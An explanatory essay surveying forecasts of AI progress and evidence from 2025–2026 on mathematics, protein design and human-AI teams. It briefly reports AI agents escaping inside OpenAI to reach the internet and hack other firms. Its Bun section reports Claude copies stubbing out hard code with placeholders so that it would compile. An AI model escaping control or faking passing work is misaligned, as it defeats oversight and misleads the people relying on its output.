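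The same reader noted that one version of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of its training. Other evidence suggested slower progress, and the reader estimated that getting from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much computing. If Byrnes is right that ten chips are enough for human level, 300 times as much means 3,000 chips, which would delay a small group but not a large company.

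Another reader argued that partial copies of the brain's algorithm should be useful, because evolution keeps only changes that are useful at the time, so each part must have helped some animal. Byrnes answered that partial copies might be useful without doing anything language models cannot already do. A third reader compared the problem to copying a modern steam engine. Engineers developed it through cruder engines that worked, but someone who copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

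Byrnes challenges his critics to name something that would slow the last stretch of progress to superhuman AI without also preventing early versions from being impressive. Inefficiency is a reasonable candidate, because an early system could be impressive but too expensive to improve quickly. The brain shows that an efficient method exists, but not how much research it would take to get from the first useful version to a superhuman one.

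### The Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes also considered whether AI systems might discover the new method themselves, which would make the discovery part of the gradual automation of research. He thought this unlikely and expected language models to remain ordinary tools. If it did happen, he wasn't sure he cared, because he was worried about the world after the discovery.

Elsewhere in the essay he used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to show that people can fail to find a valuable answer even when they badly want it. There had long been a $1 million prize for a proof. Byrnes doubted that even billions of dollars would necessarily have produced a proof, though he thought it might turn out to be simple.

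On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

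Byrnes's general point still holds, since people failed to find the answer for 167 years. But a language model helped to find it by making crucial suggestions, which a search engine does not do. This weakens his comparison of language models with ordinary research tools. The proof is also not yet an example of hidden simplicity, because Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Romero (2026) notes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

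A learning algorithm is a different kind of discovery, because no program can certify that one will lead to general intelligence. Researchers have to train it to find out. But if a run takes two weeks on ten chips, as Byrnes's figures suggest, a company with 100,000 chips could finish about 260,000 runs in a year, and AI agents could propose and judge many of them. The less computing the new method needs, the less likely it seems that only people would find it.

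Some researchers accept much of what Byrnes says about language models but reject his conclusion. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher recalls expecting a new approach to replace language models, because they need enormous amounts of data and learn only superficially after training. The researcher no longer thinks these weaknesses limit the danger much, and expects that increasingly powerful models could speed up AI research.

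Byrnes has kept his position. In July 2026 he added a note to his essay arguing that the long series of efficiency improvements in language models came largely from the models' reliance on data and computing, so a brain-like system would not need a similar series. On 4 December, two weeks after the Riemann proof, Byrnes (2026) repeated in *My AGI safety research* that the brain's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. He also said the danger he works on was the same as in 2019.

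Continued progress in language models makes the sudden arrival Byrnes forecasts more plausible, because a new method will have to do more before anyone notices it, and will by then be closer to superintelligence. But it makes his forecast of an unprepared world less plausible, because the world will have changed more by then and will look less like the one he described in 2025.

### Warnings in 2026

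Yudkowsky's fears would remain even if language models kept improving. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill us all. A year later, Yudkowsky and colleagues described several precursors that had appeared since. By March 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. In May AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI and soon reached the internet, and in July they hacked other companies.

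These events are evidence against a world in which nothing alarming happens before superintelligence, but not against Yudkowsky's main claim. He said in 2021 that people would always be able to look back and find systems that had foreshadowed the last one, but he doubted that anyone would make good use of the warning. His example was the covid pandemic, in which rich countries obtained vaccines for themselves and then did not rush to build more factories.

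By their account, OpenAI disclosed the escapes only at the end of July, and it became clear in August that the escapes had been much worse than the first announcements implied. Outsiders so had about two months less than the company to learn from them. If Byrnes is right that one training run might take an AI from obscurity to superintelligence, a delay that long could use up all the available time.

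## Whether narrow superhuman ability came before general ability

How much people learn before human-level AI arrives depends partly on the order in which abilities appear. Drexler made the clearest prediction, that specialised services would overtake people one field at a time and general ability would be their sum. Christiano's argument required only that a weaker version come before each stronger one, whether the weaker version was a specialist or a poor generalist. Yudkowsky and Byrnes expected a single learning method to master most fields quickly, after years in which its predecessors changed little. The order matters less to Barak and Edelman, and to Narayanan and Kapoor, because their argument works with narrow or broad tools, as long as the tools are good.

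### The specialists

Machines beat the best humans at single tasks long before anyone had a general system. Deep Blue defeated Kasparov at chess in 1997, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Neither program could do anything else. AlphaGo's only input was a Go position, and its only outputs were a choice of moves and an estimate of who was winning.

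In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 showed narrow superhuman ability in science. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the chemical units that make up the protein. Entrants in a blind contest had to predict shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published, and AlphaFold 2's predictions were often about as accurate as the measurements. It was superhuman in the sense that it outperformed every prediction method experts had developed. Nobody can work out such a shape by hand, so it could not be compared with a person doing the same task.

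Narrow AI systems that outperform experts are still appearing. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) describes a DeepMind model, published in *Nature* in August 2026, whose three-day hurricane forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, September 2026) compares it with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. Up to 6 September, the model had predicted storms' paths more accurately, by up to 30 per cent at five days, and their strength about as accurately. The centre's forecasters already use AI models and rank DeepMind's among their best tools, so the model was outperforming experts who had AI help themselves.

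Drexler's order looks right by date, because narrow superhuman systems existed for decades before any general one. But nobody built a general system by joining narrow ones. AlphaFold 2's knowledge of proteins and AlphaGo's knowledge of Go stayed inside those programs. Later developers mostly reused the methods behind them, especially reinforcement learning, which AlphaGo used to improve its play and AI companies now use to train language models to reason.

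### Breadth before expertise

Language models developed in the opposite order, with general ability first. They learn by predicting text on nearly every subject, so they could attempt almost any written task while they were still worse than an expert at most of them. Damon Binder, an AI risk researcher who writes as djbinder, recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that a few years earlier people mocked the leading models because they could not multiply numbers consistently. Those models could already draft a letter, although a pocket calculator was more reliable at arithmetic.

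The models then caught up with experts in some fields much sooner than in others. In mathematics, catching up took about five years. Around 2021, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer recall in *On mass-produced math* (2026), every AI system struggled with simple primary-school word problems. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), this shocked mathematicians but did not convince them that AI would matter in research, because Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. By August 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model, Astra, had produced new results on ten major open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten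 solutions would cost about $2,000 at the prices it charged for an existing model.

Training probably explains much of the difference between fields. A developer who uses reinforcement learning has to score each attempt. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program quickly, but it may take a year to find out whether a model gave a client good advice. Gary Marcus, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), likewise suspected that the released version of Astra would do best in "verifiable domains". Easy scoring can't be the whole explanation, because language models could already summarise and translate fairly well after being trained only to predict text.

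Neither of the older pictures of AI included this stage. Drexler had not expected one model to learn so many kinds of work. Stories about a lone superintelligence left out the long period in which millions of people used a mediocre generalist, and the point at which it could settle famous conjectures but still failed at ordinary office tasks.

Astra is superhuman at mathematics but is not a narrow system, because it can also do many other things, though less well. Superhuman ability in single fields therefore came before human-level ability in all fields, first in separate programs like AlphaGo and later in general models.

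### The mathematics results

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI listed 63 per cent of the problems, about 234, as fully solved, and special cases of another 27 per cent. It supplied a complete Lean proof for 42 per cent. One paper concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which lie in a vertical strip. The Riemann hypothesis says they all lie on the strip's centre line. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing sliver at each edge, and the new proof excluded them from an eighth of the strip on each side. Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis 45 days later.

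A large number of papers may not mean much, since anyone can find easy problems that nobody has bothered to solve. Binder therefore ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four, so the recent annual rate is sixteen times that record. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes a breakdown from the same analysis for the top 300. In 2026, AI systems, or people working with them, resolved 88 of these problems, and people working without AI resolved seven.

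How often papers mention a problem measures its fame better than its difficulty. But AI companies didn't choose Binder's list, so it is much harder to inflate than a count of their own papers. It also gives a clearer result than anyone had in August 2026, when *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) described an acceleration in mathematics as likely but hard to benchmark.

Binder found no support for the idea that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which a machine could reach by trying many cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found that counterexamples also made up about a fifth of the results in OpenAI's release (78 of 372).

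OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it produced results on roughly 9 per cent, using an average of about three hours of ordinary computing for each. It can still be called superhuman, because any human mathematician would have failed at nearly all of the 4,000. But its failures show that a system can be far better than people in a field and still be unable to do most of what its researchers want. The results have also had little effect outside mathematics so far. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), knew of no direct practical use for any of them, though he had no doubt that some would follow once mathematicians had understood the new ideas.

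### A test without instructions

Models can use knowledge from books to do mathematics, so it is a poor test of how well they handle something entirely new. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, is meant to measure this. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) explains that the test puts an AI system into unfamiliar environments without stating any rules or goal, so the system has to explore, remember what it finds and plan. The foundation's own *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that when the test launched that month, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent.

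A language model needs other software, called a harness, to show it the puzzle and carry out its moves. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, it scored 99.9 per cent. In November the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 per cent with the standard harness and 100 per cent with the adapted one, as Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

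The gap of about 30 points has caused some argument. Constantin's headline (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role, because even with the standard harness Astra scored more than sixty times as high as any leading model had in March. But the gap does matter for judging how much of the general ability is in the model itself. A firm that wants the puzzles solved can reasonably judge the model and its software together. Someone asking whether the model could handle the next unfamiliar task should give more weight to the lower score, since engineers won't have adapted a harness to every task in advance.

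The success also doesn't settle whether Astra is AGI. EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work but had published no score for Astra on GDPval, a test of professional tasks. Marcus made a similar objection and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

### Why nobody can date AGI

Researchers call this uneven profile jaggedness. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures hacking. On OSWorld 2.0, where a model has to use a computer as an office worker would, it scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes per task. Percentages from different tests aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks differ in difficulty, but few people who can do research mathematics would find it harder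 to use a spreadsheet and a web browser.

AI's abilities are uneven, so the date of AGI depends on the definition. Suppose a bookkeeper's job consists of ten tasks, and AI reaches the human standard at one more of them each year from 2021. AGI arrives in 2026 if it means meeting that standard at most of the tasks, and in 2030 if it means all ten. By 2030, AI will have been improving at the first task for nine years after matching the bookkeeper, so the first system to meet the stricter definition will be well above human level at much of the job. There may never be an AI system that matches a skilled person at everything without surpassing them at something.

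*AGI is not a milestone* argues that every way of defining AGI has problems. Some definitions refer to AI's effects on the world, but those effects depend on what people permit, such as whether an AI system may run medical experiments on patients. Others require humanlike understanding, which researchers don't know how to observe inside a model. Most rely on test scores, which developers can raise without making the system much more useful. The paper predicts that useful automation will reach different jobs at very different times. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) partly agree on this point in *From AGI to ASI*, although they take superintelligence more seriously. They think the future may be better described as a series of large changes than as one step when AGI arrives.

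### Designing proteins

Biology is the best case for asking what happens to specialised systems once a general one can do their work. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes a specialised model, GPT-4b micro, that the company trained on proteins together with information about their evolution and function. Later, in November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general models could design new proteins with only reasoning and code.

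In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to a chosen target, as many drugs do. It received the target's three-dimensional structure and had to propose a shape that would fit. For a target called IL-7Rα, it first suggested how the protein and target might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences for the finished shapes and chose which candidates to test. A partner company, Onava, made the proteins and measured whether they bound.

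Of 322 designs, 35 bound to their targets, or 10.9 per cent. The Japanese news site oaoage, in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), gives the numbers for each target. One target accounted for 18 of the 35 successes and another for just 1, so the ability is uneven even within this task. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares the result with the 19 per cent reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. The targets differed, so the comparison is rough. RFdiffusion's developers also used other programs to write sequences and filter candidates. GPT-6.2 therefore replaced one specialised program in the process, and the others remained in use.

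The model did better when it started from a protein that already worked. In a second experiment, it generated new sequences for the parts of small antibodies that bind to a target, and 128 of the 182 redesigned antibodies still bound.

OpenAI also ran tests entirely on computers:

| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a fixed piece of structure | 43.7% (internal research model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
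| Design a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fit a small molecule to a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion at building a protein around a fixed piece, and the model that clearly beat RFdiffusion is one OpenAI has not released. OpenAI also warns that its models may have memorised parts of some tests. The models remain weak at predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence, which AlphaFold 2 learned to do in 2020, so six years later a general model that can help design a new protein still needs a specialist model to predict structure.

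### What becomes of the narrow tools

A general model can use a specialist system without matching its ability. *AGI is not a milestone* notes that language models were at best mediocre at chess in 2025, but that a model with internet access could download a chess engine and play at a superhuman level. The early arrival of specialist systems therefore matters even though nobody built general AI by combining them, because general models can now use them, as well as any new ones that hurricane forecasters and protein chemists build.

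General models can also build narrow systems. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested an earlier OpenAI model and found that it excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). If a model can rebuild such tools on demand, the number of narrow systems may grow as general AI improves.

Cost is another reason to keep specialised programs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. Suppose a general model needs $1,000 of computing for a calculation that a specialised program does for $1. At a fourfold drop each year, the general model would take about five years to reach $1, and longer to match the specialised program if that also became cheaper. A laboratory that screens a million molecules would have little reason to wait, even if the general model were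 slightly more accurate.

The protein work suggests that general AI takes over tasks from specialized systems one at a time, starting with those that reasoning and code can handle. Specialized systems remain better suited to tasks they learned from large amounts of measured data. This division may not last, since OpenAI's internal model already beats its released one. Still, it is closer to Drexler's revised account, in which a general model coordinates other systems, than to a single mind that makes every other system obsolete.

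### The forecasts against the record

Drexler correctly predicted that superhuman specialists would come first and remain useful, but he wrongly expected general ability to come from combining them. Christiano's claim that a worse version precedes each better one fits the language models well, because people could watch them improve from primary-school arithmetic to research. But the steps came quickly, with only thirteen months between the Olympiad results and the ten open problems, which left universities little time to change how they train mathematicians.

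Yudkowsky and Byrnes were right that one kind of learner could pick up many fields without a separate engineering project for each. But that learner did not arrive suddenly, since public versions of it had been mediocre generalists for years. Byrnes also thought that imitating human text would limit language models to roughly what people already know. The mathematics results are strong evidence that current systems are not limited in this way. Imitation alone might still be, because developers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning. The record also fits Barak and Edelman's view. Proving a theorem or designing a binding protein is a short-term goal in their sense, and people have very powerful tools for such goals, while AI is still weaker at much longer ones.

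As of December 2026, AI still falls short of doing nearly all the cognitive work a skilled person can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models can complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. But the measure requires success only half the time, which is too unreliable for a job such as bookkeeping.

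Another gap is learning on the job. *AGI is not a milestone* described this as an open problem in 2025, because a system built like o3 could gain a new skill only through further training. A bookkeeper who discovers in March that one client always sends invoices late still knows it in June. A model can write itself a note, but must then find it and recognise when it applies. ARC Prize's standard harness allows such notes, and GPT-6.2 Astra still fell almost 30 points short with it. Its perfect score with the adapted harness suggests better software around a model can make up for some of what the model lacks, at least on a test the engineers know about beforehand.

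## How long augmented humans keep up

Licklider thought the useful partnership between people and computers might last 10 years or 500. The outcome of the contest Barak and Edelman describe, between AI and humans who use AI, depends on which figure is closer.

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues suggested that a field can pass through three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, though it may help them a little. In the cyborg period, people and AI have different strengths, and teams of both beat either alone. In the AI period, adding a person to the AI doesn't improve the results or makes them worse. They placed chess, Go and shogi in the AI period, programming and trading in the cyborg period, and running a company in the human period. They thought some fields might never reach the AI period and others might jump straight to it.

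How long a cyborg period lasts depends largely on how many mistakes the AI makes and whether people can recognise them. Suppose an AI system gets 73 of 100 questions right and a person overrules 20 of its answers. If 12 of these changes correct a mistake and 8 spoil a right answer, the team scores 77 and beats the AI. If the AI gets 97 right, a person who corrects all three mistakes but spoils four right answers lowers the score to 96. The period is therefore short where AI improves quickly or makes mistakes people can't recognise. It is longer where the work needs something the AI lacks, such as a bookkeeper's knowledge of a particular client. A law that requires a human signature may keep someone employed, but it doesn't prolong the cyborg period if the person signing doesn't improve the work.

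### Chess from start to finish

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but chess programs still benefited from human partners for years. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament let entrants use any help they liked. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. Only one was a program playing alone, and a grandmaster with a weaker machine outclassed it.

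Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a freestyle chess tournament with three computers and four chess programs. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), some of their opponents were grandmasters rated about 1,000 points higher. Without computers, a player rated that much lower would expect to score about one point in 300 games.

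Kasparov made the result famous in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, an essay in The New York Review of Books. He credited the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions (reprinted in The Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition*, 2010). He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer alone, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

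One tournament is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. The amateurs won the final by 2.5 points to 1.5, and most of the other successful teams included strong players. The result shows that a team could win without a chess master, but mastery may still have helped.

Two years later, a machine with 32 processors and no human partner came first among 112 entrants in the main stage of the sixth freestyle event (Nickel, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a stronger program from 2013 to judge 850 performances from the eight freestyle events held between 2005 and 2008, and about as many by computers alone from the same years. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked performances by how often their moves matched that program's, but they did slightly worse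 than the computers when he ranked by average error size. Some freestyle entrants were programs playing alone, which makes the comparison less clear, but any advantage from a human partner was already small.

The 32nd world championship in correspondence chess, where players have days to choose a move and may consult programs, was closer than the fifth. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, the world champion Jon Edwards recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth by three points. Edwards won the 32nd on a tie-break. *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a discussion on the US Chess forum, notes that nobody in that final won or lost more than two games, except the player who finished last. Edwards says in *Human champion of computer chess* (2023) that all the finalists have powerful computers and almost all know how to use them. He thinks some skill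 remains in keeping up with new programs and tools.

The human partners may still add something despite so many draws, because a slightly better team has few chances to win if good play by both sides leads to a draw. But whatever the humans add is now too small to win many games. Edwards expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to come under similar pressure within a decade.

Chess players at León in Spain were already competing with computer help in 1998, so the period in which a human partner clearly helped lasted roughly ten years. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reports Branwen's general claim that no useful combination of human and machine will last longer than that, because the human will soon be a liability. A reader objected that a game with fixed rules and no hidden information is a poor guide to other work. Branwen answered that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen should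 then not have written books that generalised from chess either. This is a fair reply to anyone who takes comfort from the 2005 tournament, but the objection still applies to Branwen's own limit, which also generalises from chess.

### Teams against their better member

Researchers have tested human-AI teams in many other fields. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together, so they could compare each team with its better member. They expressed the differences in standard deviations so that results from tests with different scoring systems could be compared.

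| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Team against the better, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| Team against the better, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| Team against the better, choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Team against the better, creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |

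AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better alone. Only 34 of the 370 measurements covered creative work, so that result could be due to chance, though it was significantly better than the result for choices.

In one set of experiments, people saw an AI system's prediction before giving their own answer, and this team did better or worse than the AI alone depending on the task. On identifying birds, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 81 per cent, and the team 90 per cent. On spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone managed only 55 per cent and the team 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

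A person and the AI could still have done much better together on the fake reviews. If they made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong about only 12 per cent of reviews (0.27 × 0.45), so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 88 per cent. People weren't good enough at judging which to believe. Showing them the AI's reasons or its level of confidence made no significant difference on average.

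This result is more worrying for the cyborg period than anything in early freestyle chess. Human-computer teams were still winning at freestyle chess eight years after a program had beaten the world champion, but in these experiments the human partner lowered the team's performance, on average, wherever AI was better than the human at the task. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, this will happen to more teams.

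Berger and colleagues dispute how far the result generalises. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that it looks so pessimistic because researchers have paid too little attention to whether people could learn to work with the AI. The example of Cramton and Stephen, who knew their programs well, supports this argument. The result also rests largely on one design, in which a person makes the final decision after hearing from the AI. More than 95 per cent of the systems worked this way, and only three experiments gave each partner separate parts of the task in advance. Those three showed a gain of 0.22, but the estimate is too uncertain to be strong evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that neither partner could attempt alone, and teams may be most useful on those tasks.

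### Programmers

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on software they had known for five years on average. They completed 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use (Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of the design). The programmers took 19 per cent longer on the tasks where they could use AI.

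The programmers also overestimated how much time AI saved them, by about 40 percentage points on average (METR, 2026). Programmers' own estimates of how much faster AI makes them may therefore be unreliable.

Other trials found gains. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a case study of a programmer working with several AI agents, summarises one trial in which 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company became 26 per cent more productive on average. Most of the gain went to junior staff, and senior programmers who knew their code showed little or none. This is consistent with METR's result, because the tools of the time helped people with what they didn't know, and METR had chosen people who knew their software very well.

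METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial, and METR (2026) estimates that AI now cuts their time by 18 per cent, with a plausible range from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more. For the new recruits, the estimated saving is 4 per cent, with a range from 15 per cent less time to 9 per cent more. Both ranges include zero, so AI may have no effect on the time either group takes.

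The true savings are probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that took two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to put up with the inconvenience. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, used assumptions chosen to favour large gains and estimated an overall speed-up of about 20 per cent.

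People report much larger speedups than the trial estimated. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. At that speed, a three-hour task takes one hour, compared with about two hours and 28 minutes by the trial's estimate for returning programmers. The same workers put the increase in the value of their work at between 1.4 and 2 times. This is smaller than the speedup because AI also leads people to do things that would not otherwise have been worth the time, such as building unnecessary interactive charts. METR's own staff, who know about the gap in the first trial, reported the smallest increases in value.

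METR (2026) used a language model to judge how long the tasks in 5,305 sessions with Anthropic's coding tool would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings for the seven staff members involved ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13. METR treats this as a soft upper limit and thinks productivity actually rose much less.

These studies can't show how close the cyborg period in programming is to ending, because none of them had AI do the same tasks alone. They measure how much AI adds to a programmer's work, but the end of the period depends on how much the programmer adds to AI's. The first can rise while the second falls. When AI does 90 per cent of a task and a person does the rest, the person looks very productive but is close to being unnecessary.

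### Doctors

The best evidence that AI can improve the quality of people's work comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each scan without AI, as is standard in Europe. In the other, an AI system sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

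In the trial, screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

Its main measure was the number of cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, because these are often aggressive. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. ecancer presents this as a 12 per cent reduction, but the plausible range runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers had set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent, and the top of the range is just below that limit.

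The Swedish trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it can't show what the radiologists contributed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* gives some idea. It tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from the British health service. Alone, the system found 54.1 per cent of cancers, while the first human reader found 43.7 per cent. Both percentages are lower than the Swedish ones partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, which gave more missed cancers time to appear. The system also raised more false alarms, about 57 for every 1,000 healthy women compared with the reader's 48. When the researchers tried it in clinics, the scans differed enough from its earlier data that they had to reset its threshold for raising an alarm. Somebody has to notice problems like that, even if AI reads each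 scan better than a person.

Diagnosis from written cases gives clearer evidence that adding a person can make AI perform worse. In a randomised trial that Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors scored 74 per cent without AI and 76 per cent with GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors mostly failed to benefit from the better answers available to them. This is only one trial, and doctors may contribute more in a clinic, where they have to gather the facts that a written case already supplies.

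Dependence on AI may also weaken the human partner. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who examine the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. They found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before they used AI routinely, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study compared two periods without a control group, so something else may have changed. But if the effect is real, a cyborg period can shorten both because AI improves and because its users get worse at the skills they need to check it.

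### One engineer and 64 copies of Claude

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports doing this in 11 days in May 2026 by supervising up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at once. He puts the cost at about $165,000 at the prices outside customers pay, and thinks the work would have taken three engineers a year by hand.

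If each engineer works 250 days a year, that is 750 engineer-days of work in 11 days, or 68 times as much per day. But the 750 is Sumner's guess about a project nobody attempted, and Anthropic owns Bun and employs him. He also says the real alternative was not to do it at all. The task suited AI unusually well, because the old code showed exactly what the new code should do, and existing tests made more than a million checks on the result.

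Those checks are good evidence of quality. The new version passed all the tests on every platform, fixed 128 bugs still in the old one, and ran 2 to 5 per cent faster on several of Sumner's benchmarks. It also introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed.

Sumner wrote little of the code but planned and supervised the work. He spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig into Rust, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Minutes into the full run, copies of Claude began to overwrite one another's work, so he banned the commands responsible. When he later asked them to make the code compile, some replaced the difficult parts with empty placeholders. He told the copies that reviewed the code to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

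Sumner contributed a better process, which is close to what Kasparov admired in the two amateurs. Without it, the work might have produced a program that compiled but did nothing useful. It is less clear how long that kind of contribution will be necessary, because his corrections were short written rules that the next model can receive at the start or learn in training.

The studies also differ in what they measured and what they compared:

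| Evidence | Measures | People without AI for comparison? | AI alone for comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Mostly quality | Yes | Yes |
| METR's two trials | Speed | Yes | No |
| METR's survey | Reported speed and value | No | No |
| Swedish mammography trial | Quality and workload | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 diagnosis trial | Quality | Yes | Yes |
| Sumner's port of Bun | Speed, with tests of quality | No | No |

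A field is in its cyborg period while people working with AI outperform AI alone. Only studies that also test AI alone can show whether a field is still in that period, and those studies used systems from 2023 or earlier. They found that adding a person often made the result worse. The newest evidence shows people getting much more done with AI, but it doesn't include tests of AI alone, so it can't show whether the people were still needed.

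### Selecting embryos

Biological augmentation works on a different timescale. Embryo selection is the method closest to use. Fertility treatment often produces several embryos, and a laboratory can read each one's DNA and predict a trait such as IQ by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The couple then chooses the embryo with the highest predicted score.

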